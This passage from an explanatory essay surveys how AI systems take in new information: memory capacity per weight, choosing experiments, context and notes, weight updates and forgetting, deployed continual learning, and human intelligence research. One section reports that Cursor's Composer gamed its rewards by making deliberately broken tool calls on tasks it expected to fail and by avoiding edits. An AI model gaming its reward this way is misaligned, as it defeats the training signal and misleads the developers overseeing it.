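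The figure for the error message is a high estimate, because much of any message is standard wording and the rest may not help. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026), one model critiqued another's work. The learner solved 26.2% of a set of mathematics problems before training and 36.6% after training on rewards alone. Adding critiques from a fixed critic raised this only to 39.6%. Also training the critic to write whatever most improved the learner's results raised it to 46.6%.

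Training can also fail to store the benefit of useful feedback in a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a model towards a better-informed version of itself can lower its score, even in an example with only three possible actions. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) reports that search agents often did better with feedback in their context, but training did not reliably preserve the improvement once the feedback was removed.

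### How much models and people can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a network can hold by training models on strings of random tokens. These have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If a string takes 700 bits to write down but only 300 with the model's help, the model has stored 400 bits of it. As the researchers added more strings, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights increased this only from 3.5 to 3.8.

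Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per weight for facts, and *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that the same researchers found 1 bit per weight for facts that appeared only 100 times in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight with a random-data test modelled on the one above. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per weight in a small set of weights added to an existing model. The amount evidently depends on the network, the material and the length of training, but most of these figures lie between one and four.

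A model with eight billion weights can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per weight. Developers have trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens. Those tokens, at three bits each, carry about 1,500 times as much information as the model can hold, so it has to discard nearly all the detail and keep what is useful for predicting other text. In experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised until they were full and then relied increasingly on general patterns.

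The measured capacity also narrows the gap between how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning supply. Ord checked his pretraining figure of three bits per token against the size of GPT-4, but he counted about 30 bits for each weight. The measured capacity would leave room for only about 0.4 bits per token in GPT-4, and about 0.002 in the eight-billion-weight model. That last figure is 20 to 2,000 times Ord's ceilings for reinforcement learning, while three bits per token would be many thousands or millions of times higher than them.

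The best-known estimate of how fast people store information in memory comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments Landauer used, in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and were tested later. He measured how much they remembered by comparing their scores with those of people new to the material. People retained about two bits per second for every kind of material, or somewhat more than a billion bits over a lifetime. The estimate is accurate only to within a factor of about ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Other researchers have disputed it, and estimates based on the number of connections in the brain are thousands of times higher.

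If Landauer was roughly right, a fairly small language model can store about 30 times as much information as a person. It can also store it much faster. A model that stored 29 billion bits in 100 days would average over 3,000 bits a second.

People's behaviour is slow too. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that it carries about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. For example, a fast typist presses ten keys a second, and each letter of English text carries about one bit of information. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister answered the objection that the fingers are the bottleneck by saying that perception, measured separately, also works at about 10 bits per second. In *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the figure leaves out unconscious control of the body, such as balance.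 Their objection seems fair, but it concerns how much the brain processes and doesn't show that people remember more than Landauer thought.

People learn language from far less text than models do. BabyLM, a contest for language models trained on a child-sized amount of text, allows 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. The model's 15 trillion training tokens are over 100,000 times as much. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the language, or nearly 2,000 a day for 18 years. Word meanings account for 12 million of these bits and grammar for only about 700. Learning 12.5 million bits from 100 million words works out to about an eighth of a bit per word, some 60 times what the model can store per token.

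The comparison makes children look somewhat more efficient than they are, because they also see what people are talking about and can ask questions. The model has also learned about law, chemistry and dozens of languages besides English. Still, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data in recent years. He thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data.

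### Choosing what to observe

A learner that can choose its observations needs fewer of them. Suppose a machine has settings from 1 to 1,000 and overheats above some unknown threshold. An engineer who tries 500 first can rule out half the possibilities whatever happens. If the machine runs safely, she tries 750, and if it overheats, 250. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities.

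Another engineer tries the settings in random order. To be certain of the threshold, he must test both the highest safe setting and the one just above it, which takes about 670 tests on average. He learns a lot from his first few tests, but after 100 only about 20 possible thresholds remain, and he would learn nothing new from about 98% of the settings he hasn't tried. The first engineer gets almost a full bit from every test because she always picks one whose result she can't predict. A training program that keeps a model's pass rate near 50% follows the same principle.

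A learner that chooses its actions can also learn things that watching alone may never reveal. Hospital records might show that patients who take a certain vitamin recover sooner, but perhaps healthier people are more likely to take it. A million more records of the same kind would still leave open whether the vitamin helps. A researcher who decides by coin toss which patients get the vitamin can find out with far fewer records, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the patients' health.

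Good choices depend on what the learner already knows. The first engineer relied on the machine having a single threshold. If it overheated at scattered settings with no discernible pattern, she too would have to test all 1,000. A more intelligent system can therefore learn more from the same number of experiments, if the world has some regularity it can exploit.

### Time and cost

Choosing each test based on the last result takes time. If every test lasts a day, the engineer needs ten days to find the threshold with ten tests. With 999 machines, she could test nearly every setting at once and finish in a day. Or she could use 31 machines to divide the range into 32 parts on the first day, then use them again on the second day to divide the part that contains the threshold. That takes 62 tests and two days. A laboratory faces the same trade-off between the number of experiments and the number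 of rounds.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways of making proteins using the molecular machinery of cells outside living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, robots mixed them and measured the yield, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes. The best one cut the cost of producing a test protein to 40% below the previous record.

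If each measurement could distinguish 100 levels of yield, it would carry at most 6.6 bits, and the whole project would carry at most about 240,000 bits. At three bits per token, that is as much information as 80,000 tokens of text, about the length of a short novel. But no text contained these results, and GPT-5 could not have reliably deduced them from what it had read. The project covered one protein and one production method, so more experiments are needed to find out how well its recipes work for other proteins or production methods.

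Proteins are a favourable case because the reactions take hours and thousands of them can run side by side. Many other processes cannot be sped up. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, whoever designs it. Adding patients would make the result more precise but not faster. Detecting rare events also requires many observations. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, doctors must treat about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A system that understood the drug well might suspect the harm beforehand or find an early sign of it in a blood test, but someone would still have to check that the sign was reliable.

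### Experience or reasoning

How much these delays matter depends on how much experience a capable system needs, and opinions on that differ widely. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that AI had nearly used up the best human data. They expected the next advances to come from agents that learn from their own actions over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results. For example, a health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

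AlphaProof, one of the paper's main examples, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more with the help of a proof checker. It shows that a system can go beyond the human examples it started with, but a proof checker supplies no facts about the world and returns results almost at once. The health assistant would get new facts but would have to wait for them. With a million users, it could collect a million months of sleep records in a month, but it would still have to wait ten years to observe ten-year outcomes.

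Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their case as the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. One reason is that the world contains many other agents, and a learner cannot fully model a million others as complicated as itself. A simulation can be useful without being complete, so Sutton and Javed go too far when they call synthetic data "a big mistake". But if they are right about the world's complexity, an agent will always need new observations, however many it has already collected.

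Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in "That Alien Message" (2008). In his story, a civilisation of very intelligent people slowly receives a series of pictures from outside its universe and needs only a handful to work out the senders' physics. He claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The arithmetic behind this is sound as far as it goes. Each bit of evidence can at best halve the number of remaining theories, so a thousand well-chosen bits could single out a theory that takes a thousand bits to state, and a webcam picture contains millions of bits.

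Most of those bits, however, describe the apple, the light and the grass, not gravity. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple also differ by only about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect. In 2023, a blogger called titotal replied to Yudkowsky that many theories much simpler than relativity would fit the same few frames. Yudkowsky had claimed only that the reasoner would consider relativity, not that it would know relativity to be true. But even considering every theory that takes a thousand bits to state would mean going through about 10³⁰⁰ theories, so a physical machine would need shortcuts or more data.

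The disagreement is partly about different kinds of knowledge. General laws are short and evidence of them is almost everywhere, so a very strong reasoner might work out many of them from surprisingly little of it. But a picture of an apple contains no information about the code of a particular lock. Most of what a doctor needs to know about a new drug probably falls between these extremes.

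## How new information is built into an AI system

Suppose a trial finds that a new blood-pressure drug becomes dangerous when patients drink grapefruit juice. A language model that finished training a year earlier cannot deduce this, so somebody has to supply the finding. A doctor can paste the trial report into the model's context. The model can save a note and look it up whenever the drug is mentioned. A developer can train the model on the report, which changes its weights. Someone, possibly the model itself, can also write a program that checks every prescription against a list of dangerous combinations.

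*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, describes a system's state as a pair (θ, *s*), where θ is the weights and *s* is anything else the system retains from experience. Training changes θ, while adding context, notes or programs changes *s* without changing the weights.

| Where the information goes | What goes in | What changes | How long it lasts | Where it breaks |
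|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Any text that fits | The text the model is reading | Until the task ends | It runs out of room |
| Notes and records | Text that someone chose to save | Files outside the network | Until someone edits or deletes them | Summaries lose detail, notes go out of date, searches miss |
| Weights | Training examples | The network itself | Until later training overwrites it | It can damage older abilities |
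| Tools and programs | Code and instructions | What the model can see and do | Until someone changes the code | It covers only the cases its author foresaw |

### Keeping experience in the context

A model can often use a worked example as soon as it has read one. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave a model with seven billion weights a description of some software tools and a user's request, and asked for the right command. The model was right 42% of the time, and every time when the context also contained an expert's response to the same request. The expert's response gave it the answer, but the researchers read 50 of the model's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them, so it was probably doing more than copying. The same model would go back to 42% without the expert's response in its context.

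Agents that work for hours fill their context with search results, error messages and old files. *LOCA-bench* (2026) compares several ways to deal with this. A program can delete old text by fixed rules, or show the model how much room is left. The model can also write code that processes a tool's output and returns only the result. To total 5,000 sales, for example, the code adds them up and puts one number into the context. This saves a lot of space, but if the user then asks which week had the lowest sales, the model has to go back to the data because the individual sales never entered its context.

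### Writing notes and retrieving records

Some developers give their models files that outlast a conversation. Anthropic's memory tool, which LOCA-bench includes, lets a model create, read, update and delete such files. Other systems search a collection of documents and copy the relevant ones into the context. In both cases, the information must enter the context each time the model uses it.

Retrieval works very well if the search finds the right record. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a seven-billion-weight model on Wikipedia articles about 2025 natural disasters, which it had never seen. The model could answer none of the questions on its own, but it got 91% completely right when the relevant article was in its context. However, the researchers supplied the right article every time, and a real search might return one about a different disaster.

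Notes also pile up, and having the model summarise them from time to time can lose details. If each summary keeps any given detail with a probability of 95%, only about 36% of the original details are left after 20 rounds. Many details can also be lost at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) describes a model that rewrote all its notes after every task. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, it rewrote them as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes.

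They call this "context collapse". A related problem is that models asked to improve their own instructions tend to make them short and general. In one case they cite, repeated rewriting kept producing advice like "create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which is correct but doesn't explain how to do it.

The Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) method keeps a "playbook" of separate entries and never rewrites the whole thing. Each entry, such as a strategy, a common mistake or a piece of working code, has an identifier and two counters for how often it has helped or misled the model. The same language model plays three roles. As the Generator, it attempts a task and marks which entries were useful. As the Reflector, it draws lessons from the attempt, and as the Curator, it turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries. An ordinary program then merges them into the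 playbook and removes near-duplicates. A bad lesson can therefore add a bad entry, but it can't erase the rest of the playbook.

The main test was AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1, with its weights frozen, averaged 42.4% without a playbook and 59.4% with one it had built on separate training tasks. It still scored 57.2% when the Reflector was not given correct solutions, because the apps showed whether the code had run. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions based on its failures, reached 46.4% and needed 1,434 attempts, compared with 357 for ACE.

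ACE did worse where the environment gave no such signal. In one finance test, the model had to label terms in company reports and got no feedback when it chose the wrong label. When it built its playbook during the test without the right answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, because the playbook filled up with lessons from wrong answers that the model had treated as correct.

A correct note can become outdated. If the hospital changes the recommended dose of a drug, an old note about it is worse than no note, because the model will probably rely on it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that tests of memory should change the facts partway through, then measure how long the system takes to detect the change and what else it damages while correcting itself. The paper also cites a finding that summaries can preserve facts about a user but lose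 the user's preferences.

### Updating the weights

Notes take up room in the context every time the model uses them, whereas information in the weights is available at no extra cost. To put it there, a training program needs a loss L, a number that measures how badly the model does on some set of examples. For each weight, the program calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. The program then changes the weights by the rule

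θ′ = θ − η∇L,

where θ stands for the old weights, θ′ for the new ones, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. In words, every weight moves a little in whichever direction reduces the loss. The program repeats this many times, usually with different examples.

Training a model on a text does not necessarily enable it to answer questions about that text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion weights on short passages and then asked it questions about them with the passage removed. The training raised its accuracy from 32.7% to only 33.5%. The model had been trained to predict those particular sentences in that order, which evidently does little to help it answer questions worded differently.

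Their system, SEAL, has the model write its own study material first. They compare this to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. SEAL works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, which they call a "self-edit". It does this five times.
2. For each self-edit, a training program trains a separate copy of the model on it.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
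4. The training program takes the self-edit whose copy did best, and trains the original model to write more like that.

After two rounds of training with 50 passages each, the model wrote noticeably better study material. The self-edits it wrote before this training raised accuracy on new passages to 39.7%, and those it wrote afterward raised it to 47.0%. Material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%. When the researchers trained on 200 passages together, accuracy was 43.8% with SEAL's material and 39.4% with GPT-4.1's.

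The data processing inequality implies that the self-edits contained no facts about the world beyond those in the passage and those the model already had. They helped because a model stores information more easily when it is worded in several ways.

Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on visual puzzles from ARC, where a few examples show how to transform a grid of coloured squares. The self-edit specified how to create more examples from the given ones, for instance by rotating them, and how long to train. A very small model with one billion weights solved none of the test puzzles from its context alone. After training on its own self-edits, it succeeded 20% of the time, and this rose to 72.5% once it had learned to write better self-edits. The experiment was small, with five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had picked these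 puzzles because a good choice of settings could solve them.

SEAL is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to judge one self-edit because it has to train and test a whole model. It also needs questions with known answers for every training passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. SEAL's self-edits are limited to training data and a few settings, and people chose the update rule. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a stream of passages and updated it after each one, it got gradually worse at answering questions about the earlier passages.

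### Why new training damages old abilities

Suppose a model predicts café bills with two weights, one for a coffee and one for a cake. Every bill so far has been €6 for one of each, and training has set both weights to €3. The next training example is a €4 bill for a coffee alone. The loss is the squared error, (3 − 4)² = 1, and its slope for the coffee weight is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the coffee weight rises from 3 to 3.2, and with enough repetitions it reaches 4. The cake weight stays at 3 because the new example has no cake. The model now predicts the right price for a coffee, but it predicts €7 for a coffee and a cake instead of the correct €6 it predicted before.

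Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The café model could fit all the bills with €4 for a coffee and €2 for a cake. It loses the old fact because the update depends only on the loss, which no longer includes the old bill. A language model has billions of weights that serve many purposes at once, so training it on medical reports can easily make it worse at arithmetic.

The oldest remedy is to replay old data. If the café model trains on both kinds of bill, the only prices that bring the loss to zero are €4 for a coffee and €2 for a cake. Another remedy is to leave most weights unchanged. The café model could keep its two weights and add a third for coffees bought without cake, which training would set to €1. It would then predict both kinds of bill correctly, but it would not have learned the actual prices, so it would predict €3 for a cake on its own instead of €2. *Continual Learning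 in Transition* (2026), a survey, lists two more classical families of methods, which constrain the direction of each update or penalise changes to weights that matter for older tasks.

Replay is effective, but the more a model has learned, the more old data it has to rehearse. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that modern models go through many stages of training, so a developer would have to preserve both what a model knows and how it follows instructions. They looked for a way to change few weights without limiting how much the model can learn.

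Their model has 1.3 billion weights in its ordinary version. In the modified version, a memory with a million slots replaces one block in the middle of the network. Each slot holds 1,024 numbers, and for each token the network consults only a few dozen slots in each of four parallel lookups. Training all the slots that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore looks for slots that the new fact uses a lot and other text uses rarely. It gives each slot the score

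(share of the new lookups that go to this slot) × log(1001 / (*n* + 1)),

where *n* is the number of batches, out of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, in which the network used that slot. A slot that every batch used scores zero, however often the new fact needs it. Search engines use almost the same formula to find the words that set one document apart from others. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots, about a twentieth of one percent of the memory.

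Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on a separate set of questions. After ordinary training of all the weights, its score had fallen by 89%. With LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, it fell by 71%. With sparse memory, it fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other methods. Sparse memory did similarly well when the model learned from 1,824 excerpts from Wikipedia articles. The version with sparse memory started with somewhat better scores, but that can hardly account for so large a difference.

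To use this method, a developer has to build the memory into the network. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds one to pretrained models and again finds that they learn quickly and forget little.

### Learning from corrected outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues instead reduce forgetting by changing what the model trains on. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate an expert's answers word for word. Much of what it learns this way, such as the expert's phrasing and the length of the answers, is unrelated to what the model is meant to learn, but still changes the weights. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer and trains on a corrected version of its own probabilities. This works as in Hübotter and colleagues' method, except that an expert's answer replaces the error message.

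The student is the model when it sees only a question *x*. The teacher is the same model (in practice, an average of its recent versions) with the expert's answer *c* in its context as well. Training reduces

D(π(·|*x*) ‖ π(·|*x*, *c*)),

the distance between the student's probabilities and the teacher's for each token of the student's answer. Where the student was already right, the two nearly agree and little changes.

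The information goes into the context first and from there into the weights. On the tool-use task, the teacher's answers were much closer to the original model's behaviour (about 1.0 bits away) than those of a model fine-tuned on the expert's answers (about 1.8 bits).

Training only on articles about the natural disasters of 2025 gave 9% completely correct answers. Fine-tuning on questions and answers about them gave 80%, and self-distillation gave 89%, close to the 91% the model achieved when given the right article. The gap between these two methods was larger for indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year. The model got 98% of these right after self-distillation and 80% after fine-tuning, so self-distillation had made the facts easier to combine with other things the model knew.

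The researchers then taught one model three skills in turn: chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With self-distillation, it learned each skill without losing the earlier ones, whereas with fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. In another experiment, a model that normally reasons at length was trained on medical answers that included no reasoning. Fine-tuning shortened its responses by almost a third and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7%. The improvement in skills also went beyond sharpening, which only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, because the improvement persisted when the model had up to 128 attempts at each question.

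Self-distillation takes about two and a half times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. It also requires a model that can learn well from its context. A model with three billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while one with seven billion did four points better and one with 14 billion did seven points better. Some forgetting remained in all cases. Students also sometimes began their answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, which they had learned from the teacher.

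In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026), an open model with 27 billion weights edited them directly, without an update rule. It did the work that a training program normally does. Given its weights, its graded answers and the means to run itself, it worked out what was going wrong, though it still needed the grades to know which answers were wrong. Its accuracy on problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 points, and it kept rising over eight sessions in a row. In one family of models, only the largest could do this, and the smaller ones either changed nothing or broke themselves.

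### Changing the tools and programs

A program that checks prescriptions for a dangerous drug combination catches it every time, even if the model has never read about it. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved entirely through changes to its code, and many of ACE's playbook entries are pieces of code, so there is no sharp line between a note and a tool. A developer can test a program before using it and go back to the old version if it fails. A company can also keep its programs and notes when it replaces its model, but it must train the new model further to give it anything the old one had learned in its weights.

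But a program handles only the cases its author thought of. The one that checks for grapefruit juice may miss grapefruit marmalade, which a model that had read the trial report would probably check for. Programs can also fail without anyone noticing. If the pharmacy's database starts listing drugs by ingredient instead of brand, the check may find no matches and approve everything.

### Different changes call for different updates

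Most of these methods come from studies that used different tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight of them on one model, Qwen3-8B. Within each test, every method had the same budget, and the model received the material in stages, without returning to earlier data. The results depended heavily on what changed from one stage to the next.

In one test, the subject changed from tool use to financial calculations, and then to biology. GEPA raised the model's accuracy in finance by almost 40 points, but lost nearly all of that gain when it adapted the instructions to biology. Self-distillation was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

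In another test, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. Each time, they trained the model on 500 facts that had changed and checked whether it could still recall facts that had stayed the same. This time, self-distillation lowered the model's score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. With GEPA, the model learned more of the changed facts than with any other method, but its best score was only 0.24, and it lost some of the unchanged facts. Among the methods that train the whole network, only standard reinforcement learning improved the model's score on changed facts without losing unchanged ones.

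The order reversed again when the signal was weak, with self-distillation doing better than reinforcement learning. The model read companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Performance got worse under reinforcement learning, presumably because it kept rewarding lucky guesses. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, compared with about 50% for guessing.

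Some agents had to carry out chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from zero to 40%. Hardly any agent completed ten-step chains, with or without learning.

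It makes sense that a method that keeps a model close to its earlier answers would preserve skills and resist corrections. But the study probably exaggerates this weakness of self-distillation. It used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the student back towards outdated answers, while in Shenfeld and colleagues' version the teacher changes along with the student. Their disaster facts were also new, so there were no old answers to overwrite. All but one of the study's results also come from a single small model. Still, it seems safe to conclude that remembering what is still true and replacing what is outdated are different abilities, and that a method can be good at one and bad at the other.

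Systems can also combine methods. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (November 2026) gave agents both notes and reinforcement learning. With the notes, the agents did not have to look things up again. Reinforcement learning made them inspect and verify more, so the changes to their weights taught them how to use the notes.

### What deployed products do

In November 2026, Liu still described frozen weights as the norm, so between releases a typical product can learn from its users only through its context, its notes and the programs around it. The user or the model can usually change a note immediately, but the weights normally change only when the developer releases a new version.

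Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has described an exception. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company updates the weights of its model Composer from users' behaviour, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions and turns users' reactions, such as keeping an edit or complaining about it, into rewards. A training program then adjusts all the weights. Cursor tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The company bases this decision largely on automatic tests, and neither the model nor its users take part in it.

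The gains were modest. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor has since released Composer 2 and, in May 2026, Composer 2.5, so these figures may not describe current practice.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written, it learned to ask users questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

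In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning "out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, which makes software for industrial cameras, has added continual learning so that its image-recognition models can adapt when a production line changes.

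Programming suits frequent updates because users react quickly. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect responses to slow as agents take on longer jobs and users check on them only every few hours. Each reaction would then carry more information, because it would concern a finished piece of work, but there would be fewer to learn from.

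## Whether learning raises intelligence or only knowledge

When a language model stores the finding about grapefruit juice in its notes or weights, it gains one more fact. The reply to the objection is a stronger claim, because it uses people as proof that a mind can raise its own intelligence by learning. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people do this, and they still disagree.

Psychologists usually distinguish two kinds of intelligence, as Raymond Cattell proposed in 1943. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has acquired, such as vocabulary. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems where earlier knowledge is little help, such as working out which shape completes an unfamiliar pattern. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this overlap general intelligence,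 or *g*. Fluid intelligence is closest to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. But a test of fluid intelligence lasts minutes, so it measures how well people solve new problems and provides little evidence of how fast they learn over months.

### Schooling

People with more education score higher on IQ tests, partly because people with higher scores stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering 615,812 people, using only studies that had some way to separate this from any effect of education on scores. The average IQ is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

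| Who the studies compared | People | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar test scores when young who then got more or less education | 51,645 | 1.2 points |
| People who did or did not have to stay longer because the law changed | 456,963 | 2.1 points |
| Children born just before or just after the cutoff date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 points |

The law changes provide the most convincing evidence, because the pupils did not choose the extra schooling. Norway added two compulsory years in the 1960s, in different districts at different times. When the army tested men from the affected districts, they scored about 3.7 IQ points higher for each extra year of schooling. In studies of such law changes, the gains were as large at age 70 as at 18. The school-entry studies found the largest gains, but many of their tests covered material taught in class, and none of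 them followed the children into adulthood.

Comparing people with similar early scores can overstate how much university raises later scores. Suppose two children both score 110, one of them on a lucky day. The other is abler, so she is more likely to go to university and to score higher later, and the comparison wrongly treats the difference in their later scores as an effect of university. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected one of the datasets for this problem and for a crude adult test, and found a gain of only 0.4 points per year of higher education.

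A gain in IQ could still reflect improvement in separate skills rather than in general intelligence, or *g*. A pupil who learns more words will do better on the vocabulary part of a test without getting better at anything else. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains on tests of fluid intelligence too, but nearly all the studies they analyzed reported single tests, so they could not tell whether *g* had risen.

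*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) examined whether schooling raises general intelligence (*g*) or only particular skills. It used data from 1,091 Scots who were invited to take ten tests at about 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at 11. If schooling raises *g*, it should raise every score in proportion to how strongly that test reflects *g*. The data fitted better with a model in which schooling affects particular test scores directly. After allowing for the score at 11, people with more schooling did better on seven of the ten tests, especially on remembering stories. Schooling made no clear difference to the other three, which all test short-term or working memory.

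This is only moderately strong evidence against a general gain. Schooling might have raised *g* in these people's youth, and the effect might have faded over almost 60 years. The rival models also fitted the data nearly as well. The seven tests included reasoning about abstract patterns, so the "specific skills" went well beyond facts learned at school. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling could improve such skills because knowledge gives people better strategies for remembering and reasoning.

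Few studies have measured learning itself. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* followed about 69,000 subscribers to an online training programme through 100 days of practice. People with more education improved slightly more, but they may have been better learners before they went to university.

### Training working memory

If schooling is too broad to isolate the cause, researchers can try to train a basic ability directly. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and process it, as when adding 48 and 37 without paper. People with good working memory tend to have high fluid intelligence, so psychologists hoped that training working memory would raise fluid intelligence. In a typical exercise, a person watches a stream of letters and presses a key whenever the current letter matches the one two places back. Later rounds use three places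 back, then four.

People who practice working-memory tasks get much better at them. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* cites a review of 87 studies that found gains of about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or very similar ones, which would be 12 points on the IQ scale. The gains were about 0.3 standard deviations on other working-memory tasks and below 0.1 on reasoning, reading and arithmetic.

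Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report an even smaller effect from a larger set of studies that also covered video games, music and chess. The average gain on abilities distantly related to the training was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to zero when they corrected for unpublished failures and counted only studies whose comparison group also did some activity. Without such a group, trained people may score higher because they know they were trained and try harder on the final test.

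One large trial suggests otherwise. In *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 31 first-grade classes in the German city of Mainz to 25 half-hour training sessions or ordinary lessons. Shortly after the training, the 279 trained children scored no higher on a fluid-intelligence test than the 293 others. They did score higher after six months, and still did after a year. Three years later, the trained children were 16 percentage points more likely to enter an academic secondary school.

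Most earlier trials followed participants for only a few months, so they could have missed an effect that takes longer to appear. But a single trial with many outcomes can't overturn dozens of others, and it needs repeating. Its participants were also six and seven years old, and children's abilities at that age are probably easier to change than adults'. For now, the human evidence supports a modest form of the reply, that years of varied learning raise performance on many kinds of problem, including some new ones. A few weeks of practice at one task mostly improve performance on that task.

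### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, arguing that learning cannot give a mind any new concept. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005) records how he restated the argument thirty years later.

Suppose a girl is trying to find out what "dax" means in a card game. She guesses red, then square, then red and square, and the last guess fits every card. To make that guess, she must already have been able to think about cards that are red and square, so the game taught her only which of her concepts goes with the word. Fodor holds that all concept learning works like this, because it consists of forming and testing hypotheses, and a learner can only form hypotheses from concepts she already has.

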